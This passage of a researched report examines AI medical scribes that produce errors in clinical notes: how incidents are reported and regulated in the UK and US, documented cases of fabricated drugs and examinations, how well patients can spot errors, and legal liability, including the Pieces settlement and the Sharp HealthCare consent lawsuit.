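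When a scribe is not a medical device, its supplier has no duty under device law to report serious incidents to the MHRA. NHS digital safety standards still apply, so the supplier has to assess the product's risks, and the hospital has to keep a hazard log and a monitoring plan. Staff can still file a local incident report, which should reach the national database. But the MHRA loses its most direct way of learning about problems from the supplier, which sees them across all its customers.

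The duty has limited effect because a manufacturer can report only what it learns, and it will not hear about the fall if no one at the hospital connects it with the scribe. Device status also doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company has checked the product. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, declare their own compliance. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, found that many AI products had entered the market this way.

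HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission's September 2026 recommendations include more regular performance reports on AI devices, a way for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks, and an improved Yellow Card scheme. The commission had collected 761 responses beforehand. In MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), an industry organisation argues that surveillance "must move from reactive incident reporting to a proactive, lifecycle model". The commission also wants to update the definition of a device. Better surveillance of devices would still miss an ordinary scribe unless the government changed that definition.

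The MHRA's guidance covers only Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the European Union's device regulation, and Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* suggests that the EU's approach to scribes remains uncertain. The same scribe could count as a medical device in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, and the reporting duty would then apply only in Northern Ireland.

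### The United States and its device reports

U.S. regulation is also unsettled. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether scribes are regulated as medical devices, and cite 2022 guidance on decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. A vendor that treats its scribe as ordinary documentation software would not expect to file these reports.

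Past reports on other AI products show how much a mandatory reporting system can miss. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses. The reports don't record how many patients the devices had served, so nobody could turn these figures into rates.

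In a 2024 review, *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined 429 reports to see whether AI had played a part. It possibly had in 108 (25%), and another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. The reports concerned products that the FDA already listed as AI devices, so the reviewers at least knew that AI was present. A report about a wrong dose in a note may not even show that.

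### England's registry and national database

In addition to its device rules, England has a central registry of scribe suppliers, which NHS England opened in January 2026. Suppliers that join are asked to provide evidence about their product and explain how they monitor its performance. However, they certify themselves, and Ontario's procurement test had shown how little a supplier's own statements can establish. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states that it carries out only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of the companies. A completed form is useful to a hospital that knows what to ask next, but a place on the registry does not prove that a scribe is accurate.

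Advice differs on whether suppliers must register their products as medical devices. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* says they generally will need to, while NHS England's guidance asks for registration with the MHRA "as applicable". The difference matters for surveillance because the reporting duty applies only to suppliers whose products are medical devices, even if a competitor's non-device product is similar.

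Under the guidance, safety concerns about any scribe go through the hospital's incident system to the national database. Hospitals should also audit notes, and collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. This is better than relying on reports, because an auditor can find errors that nobody has noticed. As of May 2026, however, NHS England had not published its planned guidance on evaluating and monitoring scribes, although its planning framework already directed hospitals to deploy them "at pace".

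On the day the MHRA's guidance appeared, NHS England and the MHRA wrote to hospital leaders. In the letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they asked boards to make sure that incident reporting arrangements are "clear and understood". They also asked for contracts that give hospitals the right to monitor performance and deal with new risks, including when the vendor updates the AI model. With that right, a hospital could get the version history it needs to investigate a report.

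England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an inquiry into scribes in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* cites signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are too immature for anyone to be confident that emerging risks are being identified. The inquiry will cover adult hospital care and examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

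In its briefing *AVT* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve expects the inquiry to concentrate on scribes that are not devices. This may read too much into HSSIB's announcement. HSSIB says it will use an analysis framework developed for generic AI systems, but it does not exclude scribes that are devices.

Experience with electronic prescribing gives some reason to doubt that hospitals will share lessons about AI scribes unprompted. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* found that lessons about prescribing software often travelled through informal networks and did not reach every hospital, even though the software is widely used and its dangers are well known. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* counts 27 scribes in use in England, so one hospital could easily discover a fault that another hospital with the same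 product never hears about.

### Voluntary reporting in the United States

In August 2026, ECRI opened a route for reporting AI problems through its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has taken reports about medical technology since 1972 (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Anyone who works in healthcare can report a suspected AI error, even if a clinician caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

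The route accepts reports about any AI tool, so someone reporting a scribe doesn't have to know whether it is a device. ECRI can also compare cases from different hospitals, which no single hospital can do. The route runs alongside ECRI's patient safety organisation, and ECRI asks hospitals to keep filing the reports that state and federal rules require.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Scribes were the tools that respondents encountered most often, at 37%, but that figure doesn't measure how often scribes made errors. The 35% who were unsure may be the most useful result, because ward nurses are unlikely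 to be better than safety staff at telling whether they have seen an AI error.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also favours voluntary reporting. Its 2025 guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, recommends that hospitals share reports of AI safety events confidentially, with identifying details removed. This could reduce fear of blame. But an anonymised report needs to include the product's name and version, or other hospitals won't know whether they have the same problem.

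### What a report would need to contain

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a set of fields for reports about any healthcare AI. The ramipril case shows what these fields could look like for a scribe.

| Proposed field | Entry in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The scribe's name and the version in use on the day of the call |
| Intended use and setting | Drafting notes, telephone consultation |
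| State of the input | Phone audio, and whether the recording still exists |
| Output and its uncertainty | "Ramipril 10 mg", with no warning that the dose was uncertain |
| User response | The doctor signed without changing the dose |
| Downstream action | Another prescriber renewed the drug at 10 mg |
| Severity | Dizziness and a fall |
| Affected subgroup | Patients whose first language is not English |
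| Corrective action and recurrence | Corrected the record, then checked other notes for changed doses |
| Exposure denominator | Visits recorded with that version |

The nurse who saw the fall could fill in perhaps two of these rows, and a longer form would probably lead to fewer reports. Once somebody identified the visit, the hospital's systems could supply most of the rest, including the product, the version, the draft and the doctor's edits, so the reporter would only have to describe what happened.

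The state of the input is the most urgent field because the evidence can be deleted. If the vendor erases recordings after a few weeks, an investigator who opens the case months later can't tell whether the patient said 5 mg and, if so, whether the speech recogniser or the language model changed it to 10 mg. Filing a report should automatically stop the deletion of any remaining audio, transcript and draft. To investigate errors that surface years later, the hospital would need to have kept at least the draft and the transcript from the start.

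An incident report should record whether the doctor deleted the error or signed it, because that shows whether the doctor's review worked. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of AI advice in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation. The study looked at a decision-support tool, not a scribe, but the same distinction applies. Both kinds of error call for a better product, and signed errors also call for better review.

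The software version matters in an incident report because a vendor can change the model without changing the product's name. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates. If reports name only the product, complaints about a fault introduced by one update will be mixed with months of complaints about earlier versions, and a hospital won't be able to tell whether the vendor has fixed the fault.

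The number of reports can rise while the rate per visit falls, if clinicians use the scribe for more visits. Suppose a hospital receives three reports of invented examinations in the quarter before an update and six in the quarter after, while the number of visits recorded with the scribe rises from 10,000 to 30,000. The reported rate has fallen from three per 10,000 visits to two. The error rate may not have fallen, because staff might also have become less willing to report.

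Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that nobody has tested their wider scheme in practice. For scribes, though, the denominator should be one of the easiest fields to fill, because the software logs every visit it records. Dai's team could count all 50,123 encounters without asking physicians.

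## Individual cases reported by patients and doctors

Incident reports seldom explain how a false statement got into a note or who realised it was false. A few doctors and patients have described such cases in more detail to colleagues, journalists and Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One well-documented case can prove that an error got past a reviewer, and it often shows how the error was discovered. Nobody knows how many other errors went unnoticed, so these cases can't show how common such errors are.

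### Errors that doctors noticed

In *The double-edged sword*, Dawood (2025), a trainee GP in London, describes finding an instruction to the patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant, in a scribe's summary. Nobody had mentioned the drug in the consultation, and it wasn't in the scribe's transcript. The language model must therefore have added it after transcription, so software that compared the note with the transcript would have had a good chance of catching it.

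The brand name Prozac probably made the error easier to notice, because British doctors usually prescribe the drug under its generic name, fluoxetine. Dawood doubted that any colleague in the UK would have authorised Prozac.

Dawood published this story in August 2025. The Next Web later presented it as one of the errors that Healthwatch England had collected, and wrote that in such cases "a real sentence was rendered slightly wrong", but the instruction was not based on a real sentence. Anyone tallying cases from the news could easily count it twice, once as a doctor's report and once as a patient's.

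Cardiologists at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, found a similar error in an AI draft, which said "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer history (Meijer and de Jong, 2026, *Transforming Cardiology with AI*). The same scribe wrote "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, instead of pantoprazole, a stomach medicine. A doctor would easily notice plant care in a medication list, but the chemotherapy advice is harder to spot because it would be normal in an oncologist's note. The cardiologists were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan and decided that this was unsafe with AI drafts.

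Both of these fabrications were instructions to continue a treatment, as was the false metformin instruction at Davis. "Continue" is a common word in treatment plans, so a language model may tend to add it to any drug or therapy that seems to fit. Three examples are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital could easily test the idea by searching its drafts for "continue" and checking those lines against the transcripts.

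*AI scribes in practice* (Haysom, 2025) includes examples collected from the audience of a webinar held by Avant, an Australian insurer that covers doctors. One doctor reported that a scribe "made up a whole neurological exam when I didn't perform one". The doctor had described one or two findings and guessed that the scribe had predicted the rest. A neurological examination tests functions such as strength, reflexes and sensation, so invented normal results could wrongly reassure a colleague who was worried about a stroke. It is unclear from the one-line account whether the doctor noticed the error before or after signing the note.

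Other doctors at the webinar reported breast cancer recorded on the wrong side and a 12-year-old recorded as 21, an error a registrar corrected before finalising the note. One had seen a letter that dropped the word "not", making a patient without epilepsy appear to have it. The letter ended with the words "dictated not sighted", meaning that the author had not read it before it went out. Doctors used that phrase long before AI scribes, but sending letters unread is more dangerous when a scribe is used.

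### Errors that got past the reviewer

An AI scribe wrongly recorded that a patient in England had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other conditions. According to The Next Web, the test result said "null demyelination" and the scribe dropped "null". This error is an alteration, because the scribe reversed a real result. The case seems to be the same as one in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, in which a healthcare professional spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary of their own care. Staff eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typo. A patient without medical training might have believed the misdiagnosis.

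Rebecca Green had agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe. After surgery for kidney stones, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor. It said that she was taking very small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green told Australia's ABC that she had never taken the mushrooms (Gefen, 2026, *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*).

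Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case. After she complained, the urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not determine exactly how the claim had got there. The urologist said it appeared to come from dictation or transcription, so the scribe is a likely but unproven source. The suggested link with the bleeding made the false claim more dangerous, because it could give a family doctor less reason to look for another cause.

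The false diabetes record in London came from Anima Health's Annie, a tool that summarises documents sent to a GP practice and does not listen to visits. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Annie produced a summary for a healthy man in his twenties around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and probable angina, and listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. The document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

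An NHS representative said that a member of staff had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one, so the fabrication entered the record despite the practice's review. The scribe, Annie, was a registered medical device, unlike many others, although only in the lowest-risk class.

The patient then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, which he assumed was an administrative error. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his record together. Nolan does not report whether the practice later corrected it. If the tool had invented a condition with no screening programme, the patient would not have received a letter that could alert him to the error.

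Staff described these three errors as a typo, a problem with dictation or transcription, and a one-off human error. If they used the same words in incident reports, a search like Pennsylvania's would miss all three.

An error can also spread before the patient finds it. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* (2026) describes a physician assistant on medical leave who found wrong dates for the start of symptoms and new problems recorded as long-standing ones. Other clinicians had copied the errors into later notes, and the discrepancies were making it harder to get disability benefits. The source is an anonymous Reddit post, so it is weak evidence about that patient. But the copying is plausible, and correcting the first note would leave the later ones wrong.

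### Healthwatch England's stories and polling

Healthwatch England began its 2026 research after patients told their local Healthwatch groups that scribes were causing errors in their records. It gathered 44 stories through a short voluntary survey. The invitation asked for any experience of scribes and said the answers would show whether patients needed better information about them. Not all 44 stories report errors. Several of the published ones are about consent, and one praises a clinic letter for being more accurate than some earlier ones. Nobody knows how many visits the 44 stories came from.

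The watchdog also commissioned YouGov to poll 4,039 adults in April 2026, all in England according to *Patients voice concern over GP AI transcription tools* (Pickover, 2026). Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past 12 months, nearly 90% were not aware of any scribe. Many of these patients probably saw a clinician who didn't have one, since *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports that only 14% of British GPs were using a scribe in August 2025. The poll can't distinguish them from patients whose clinician used a scribe without telling them.

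A patient who doesn't know about the scribe can still notice a false statement, but will probably blame the doctor rather than the scribe. Under NHS guidance, clinicians should mention the scribe at the start but don't need the patient's opt-in consent. In the poll, 81% wanted clinicians to ask before using a scribe, and 69% said a clear commitment to check its output would make them more comfortable.

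Comfort also depended on the subject, with 48% comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check but only 23% when discussing domestic abuse. If a patient keeps quiet about abuse because the visit is being recorded, the note will have a serious gap that checking it against the recording can't reveal.

Patients were finding errors in their records before AI scribes became common. *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (Healthwatch England, 2025) reports a March 2025 poll of 1,800 adults about errors of any origin. In the poll, 23% had noticed inaccuracies or missing details, and 9% of those said their records listed a condition they did not have. That is about 2% of everyone polled, or roughly 37 people. Patients mostly blamed careless note-taking and poor transfer of information between services.

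The 23% is a share of people, whose records may go back decades, so it can't be compared with the share of AI notes that contain errors. It does give a sense of how common other record errors are. A patient who finds a false diagnosis can't assume that a scribe wrote it, and an increase caused by scribes could easily go unnoticed among complaints about older mistakes. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

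An increase in complaints would not prove that AI scribes are making more errors. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports that 89% of the feedback on AI that Healthwatch received in 2025 came in the second half of the year. That feedback covers all uses of AI, including patients asking chatbots for advice, and the rise could reflect wider use, more publicity or more errors.

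### Which errors a patient could recognise

The patient is usually the only other person who was at the visit, and has one note to check while the doctor may have 20. But patients can judge some parts of a note much better than other parts. The table gives a rough estimate of who could recognise each of five false statements. The first four come from the cases above, and the last is hypothetical.

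| False statement | Patient | Clinician at the visit | Clinician who reads the note later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes psychedelic mushrooms | Yes | If they remember the conversation | Only by asking the patient |
| "Continue Prozac" | Yes | If they remember the plan | Perhaps, if the record shows no prescription |
| Findings from a neurological examination that nobody performed | Perhaps | If they remember the visit | Unlikely |
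| Demyelination | Unlikely without medical training | By checking the test result | By checking the test result |
| No heart murmur, when the doctor heard one and said nothing | No | If they remember the finding | Only by listening to the heart again |

Patients are the best authority on their own habits, past illnesses and medicines. They also know whether they agreed to a recording, which is at issue in a lawsuit over an allegedly false consent statement at Sharp HealthCare, a California hospital group. Invented examinations are harder for patients to spot. They know if nobody tapped their knees, but most won't realize that "reflexes symmetrical" means a reflex test was recorded. A summary in plain words, such as "the doctor tested your reflexes", would give them a chance to object.

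Patients can sometimes spot omissions too. The Next Web describes a case in which a consultant told a patient to ask for more of their migraine medicine, but the summary didn't mention it.

Patients may also remember a visit for longer than the clinician does, since it may have been their only appointment that month. In *I Was an Enthusiastic Early Adopter of AI Scribes*, Gooch, an English GP, describes rereading a scribe's note six weeks after an appointment. Gooch found no factual errors but couldn't recall the patient clearly enough to work out what was missing.

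Older patients may be less likely than younger ones to notice errors in their records. In the 2025 poll, 33% of people aged 18 to 24 had noticed inaccuracies, compared with 17% of those over 65. Older people tend to have longer records and take more medicines, so their records probably don't contain fewer errors. Healthwatch England could not tell whether younger people's records had more errors or younger people were more aware of them. Patients may also miss errors because the NHS App usually shows only a summary of the GP record, often going back no further than November 2023.

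Patients who find an error may not be able to prove it. A patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes on the app did not match their recollection or what they had meant to say. Only a recording could show what a patient said, and OLVG deletes its recordings after a week. In the 2025 poll, 20% of people who had noticed inaccuracies had struggled to convince staff of something in their medical history because it was not in the record.

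Patients would do better to check the note before they leave. *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026) describes a doctor in Pennsylvania who showed a patient the AI summary at the end of a 30-minute visit. One of the doctors at Avant's webinar instead gives patients copies of letters and asks about errors at the next appointment, but a false instruction may have caused harm by then. Checking on the spot takes time, and some patients will hesitate to correct a doctor face to face. Green had agreed to the scribe partly because she didn't want to seem difficult. A doctor could make it easier for patients to speak up by reading out the medicines, allergies and plan and asking what was wrong or missing.

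Healthwatch England recommends telling patients who to contact if they find an error later. That contact should ask for the date of the visit, so that the hospital can check whether an AI scribe drafted the note, and should correct the record and pass the complaint to the safety team.

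## Legal responsibility for a false note

Nobody has publicly reported a malpractice ruling or claim based on a scribe's fabrication. In September 2026, Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to scribes at all. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the outlet that this "doesn't mean there are zero", because such lawsuits take a long time to get through the courts. Confidential settlements would also not be public. Lawyers therefore have to rely on general negligence, product liability and contract law, which varies between countries and American states.

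WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, a law-journal article, says that American Medicare rules require the person responsible for the patient's care to review and sign entries in the record, even when a scribe is used. The signature does not determine whether that person has to compensate a patient, or whether the hospital or the vendor should pay as well.

### A late cancer diagnosis

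Suppose a woman of 52 sees her family doctor about an ache in her left breast. They spend most of the appointment on her blood pressure, and the doctor asks her to come back in two weeks for a breast examination. The scribe's draft contains the line "Breast examination: no masses found", a phrase that scribes also fabricated in Ontario's procurement test. The doctor signs the note. At the second appointment a different doctor reads it, assumes the examination has been done and tells her to return if the ache gets worse. Ten months later she finds a lump, and a biopsy shows cancer.

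| Defendant | Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Negligence | Signing the note fell below a competent doctor's standard and caused harm | Showing that the delay changed the outcome |
| First doctor | Breach of the professional duty to keep accurate records | The record was false or misleading | A regulator can discipline the doctor but does not compensate the patient |
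| Health system | Responsibility for an employee | The doctor was negligent at work | The doctor may not be an employee |
| Health system | Its own negligence | It chose, introduced or monitored the scribe carelessly, and this caused harm | Other products might have made the same error |
| Vendor | Product liability | A defective design or inadequate warning caused harm | The doctor's signature, and whether software is a product |
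| Vendor | Breach of contract | The vendor broke a specific promise | The hospital signed the contract, not the patient |
| Vendor | Misleading advertising | A claim about the scribe was false or misleading | Working out what an advertised error rate measured |

Negligence by the first doctor looks fairly easy to establish. The doctor could have checked this line without a transcript, just by remembering that no examination had taken place. Failing to examine the patient at the first visit might also be negligent, but that would be an ordinary malpractice claim that does not depend on the scribe.

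Causation is harder to prove, and according to WJLTA, such a claim requires a narrow chain of events. The woman has to show that the false line changed her care. If the second doctor never opened the note, or would have skipped the examination anyway, the fabrication made no difference. She also has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have led to a better outcome.

The traditional test is whether the delay more likely than not caused the harm, so a claim can fail even when the delay was serious. Suppose 80 of every 100 women with this cancer survive if doctors diagnose it promptly, and 60 survive if they diagnose it ten months late. Of the 40 who die after a late diagnosis, 20 would have lived if diagnosed promptly. The chance that the delay caused any one of those deaths is exactly half, which is not "more likely than not", so each family would lose. English courts generally apply this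 all-or-nothing test to delayed diagnoses. Some American states instead let patients claim for the lost chance of survival.

### The hospital and the vendor

A patient can sue the hospital over its own decisions as well as its doctor's. The Criterion AI, a blog and not an authority, suggests that a hospital could be liable if it introduced a scribe without adequate validation, without training doctors on its limitations or without a review procedure. That is a plausible application of existing law, but the woman would still have to show that the hospital's failure caused this error. If every scribe occasionally invents an examination, buying a different one might not have helped her. She would do better to argue that the hospital should have removed the template's examination section or audited enough notes to find that the scribe was filling it in.

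Hospitals will also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen such errors, because the Ontario audit is public. *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, from the Canadian personal injury firm Gluckstein, discusses the audit's findings and warns that flawed records could influence later diagnoses.

The case against the vendor would probably concern the scribe's design. The woman's lawyers could argue that a safer product would leave the examination section blank unless the doctor spoke the findings aloud. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, two of three commercial scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. The third did not, which suggests that a safer design was feasible. A claim that the vendor failed to warn users is weaker when the vendor tells every clinician to check the draft, although this general instruction is much less useful than a warning that the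 product tends to invent examinations.

The vendor would reply that the doctor, not the software, put the line in the record by signing the note. Courts do not usually excuse one party because another was careless in a foreseeable way, and a hurried doctor signing an unread note is very foreseeable. Whether the woman can use product liability law depends on where she lives. American courts disagree on whether software is a product. The European Union's revised product liability directive expressly includes software and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

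### Proving that nobody examined the patient

The fabrication would help the defence in court. The woman would say that nobody examined her, and the doctor's lawyer would produce a signed note, apparently written at the time, giving the result of an examination. A recording would help her a great deal because it would contain the doctor's request that she come back for an examination, though it could not rule out that the doctor examined her without speaking.

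A Washington state court has ruled that the state's medical records law does not give patients a right to recordings made by ambient AI scribes. Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that Gail Renee Raphael asked for the audio of a telehealth visit at The Vancouver Clinic. Her physician had withdrawn from her care at the end of that visit. The law lets patients see their recorded health information unless it was compiled solely for administrative purposes. On August 7, 2026, the judge in *Raphael v. Mantei* decided that helping a physician write a note was an administrative purpose.

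The American Medical Association and two Washington associations had supported the clinic. They compared recordings to dictation and handwritten jottings, which help a physician write the record but are not part of it. The comparison works for most of what is in a recording, but it overlooks that, in a dispute about fabrication, a recording is independent evidence of what people said, while jottings contain only what the doctor chose to write. A recording could also clear a doctor who had described the examination aloud, if the patient had forgotten it.

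The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it, and Raphael did not allege that her note was false. The case also concerned a patient's right to request records, which is separate from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can make the other hand over evidence. The medical associations also want recordings protected from discovery. If a patient's cancer appears ten months later, the vendor may have erased the audio long before.

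### Hold-harmless clauses

The contract between the hospital and the vendor can determine who ultimately pays. In a hold-harmless clause, one party agrees not to hold the other responsible for certain losses. It often comes with an indemnity, a promise to cover those losses. The Criterion AI describes vendors that try to disclaim liability in their terms of service by calling the scribe a "documentation aid".

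Suppose a court awards the woman $1 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the hospital and 30% to the vendor. Without an indemnity clause, the vendor bears $300,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor against patients' claims, the hospital bears the full $1 million. The clause does not reduce the woman's award or stop her from suing the vendor, because she never agreed to it. But it removes much of the vendor's financial reason to fix the examination section.

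The wording matters because a clause may exclude losses caused by the vendor's own negligence, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce very one-sided terms. Small practices are in the worst position because they may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and many malpractice policies do not cover liability a doctor takes on by contract. A large buyer can write the contract itself, as Supply Ontario did. Its approved vendors scored well for accepting that contract, so companies will evidently agree to a buyer's terms when enough business depends on it.

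### The Pieces settlement

A vendor can also get into legal trouble over its advertising even if no one proves that a patient was harmed. The best-known case involves Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarised hospital patients' conditions and drafted notes. The software used a live feed of patient data from at least four major Texas hospitals, which differs from a scribe's usual source. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

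In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Pieces and said its investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its reported hallucination rate, and no court ruled on the dispute. The company told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucinations and did not mention safety, although the Attorney General's press release had described a risk to the public.

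The agreement imposed no fine. Pieces has to explain clearly what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces must also tell customers about the types of data or models behind the product, its known risks and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely. The terms last five years, though according to Pieces the attorney general could end them after one year on request.

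To support an advertised rate below 1 per 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 outputs without finding a single severe hallucination. At the £5 a note that Asgari's team paid each doctor, reading each output once would cost £1.5 million. Pieces could reach a low figure for less money by defining "severe" narrowly, and it said that its rate relied on a classification by severity. To interpret the figure, a buyer would need the definition, the number of outputs that people had checked and the method of checking.

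Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and used its technology in a new product, SmarterNotes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. The settlement did not set a standard for other companies, and Abridge still gives no false-alarm rate for its filter.

### Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

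The lawsuit closest to a case about a fabricated entry concerns consent to recording. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego on November 26, 2025. De Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, reports Saucedo's allegation that he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from a July appointment. The complaint alleges that Abridge's software automatically inserted into patients' charts statements that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened.

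The complaint also alleges that when Saucedo contacted the clinic, it apologised, confirmed that it had recorded the visit and told him the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. He wants damages, corrected records and an order against using the scribe without proper consent. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that these are only one side's allegations.

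In spring 2026, EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the case as still open. No ruling on the allegations has become public since. EMARKETER also noted that Abridge gives clinicians a script for asking patients' permission. If Saucedo's account is accurate, his clinician did not use the script, and his chart recorded consent anyway.

It is unclear whether a language model invented the consent statement. *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, a repost of a news article, quotes the complaint as calling the text "boilerplate language", which suggests a fixed template. The statement about Saucedo would be equally false either way, but a template could make a large difference to the lawsuit. A class action, in which one person sues on behalf of many, is much easier to bring when thousands of charts contain an identical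 sentence than when they contain different hallucinations that each require separate proof.

California's wiretapping law may provide $5,000 per violation, and the complaint estimates that Sharp recorded more than 100,000 patients. At one violation per patient, 100,000 patients would bring the total to $500 million. The woman with the late cancer diagnosis would have to prove her injury in detail, while Saucedo's wiretapping claim depends mainly on whether Sharp recorded him without permission. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to bring consent cases first, and the shortage of cases about false clinical findings is weak evidence of how often those findings harm patients.

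Later lawsuits have followed that pattern. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, objecting to the recording of confidential conversations and their transmission to outside systems (*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a similar case under Pennsylvania law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) reports that a parent has sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over claims that Abridge used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes those claims. These three cases are mainly about privacy, so a win for the patients would not establish who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis or an invented examination.

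Fisher Phillips advises companies to turn off any text that records consent by default and to have a person confirm consent separately. This simple fix would work equally well for any other template sentence that records an action by default, such as "medications reviewed with patient".

### Billing for examinations that never took place

American clinicians also use their notes to justify what they charge. Abridge (2025) wrote in announcing its contract with Sharp that health systems are paid for "the care they document they deliver". If a note records an examination that never happened, the bill based on it may also be false.

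UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a university guide to billing compliance, lists automatically generated records of examinations that nobody performed among the main risks of scribes. It describes the scribe as "invisible to the payers", meaning that insurers care whether the note reflects what happened, regardless of how the clinician produced it. An insurer's auditor who reads a fabricated "no masses found" cannot tell from the note alone that it is false.

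For most American office visits, the charge now depends on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent, so an invented breast examination might not change it. It matters more when payment requires a particular examination. Invented diagnoses are probably a greater financial risk, because they can make the visit look more complex and raise what some insurers pay for the patient's care over the year.

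An honest billing mistake is not fraud under the federal False Claims Act. The government has to show that the biller knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth. One missed fabrication is unlikely to meet that test. A clinic that knew its scribe was inventing examinations and kept billing from unchecked notes would be at much greater legal risk. Even without fraud, a clinic generally has to repay Medicare for overpayments it discovers. A clinic whose audit finds invented examinations therefore has to act, which may discourage some clinics from auditing.

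### What insurers and NHS England tell clinicians

Insurers and health authorities mostly give clinicians the same instruction, to check the note before signing it. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, an American malpractice insurer, warns that clinicians may review notes less carefully as they come to rely on the scribe. Healthcare Dive reports the insurer's concern that they could approve notes without reading them critically or assume that the scribe had captured everything important. In Australia, the insurer Avant tells doctors that they remain responsible for the accuracy of their records and need to check what a scribe writes.

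NHS England also expects clinicians to review the output. In its guidance on scribes, it warns the organisations that deploy them that they may still be liable for claims arising from a scribe, describes the law as largely untested, and recommends contracts that make the supplier's responsibilities clear. This is more useful to a hospital than a reminder to clinicians, since the individual doctors it employs don't negotiate the contract.

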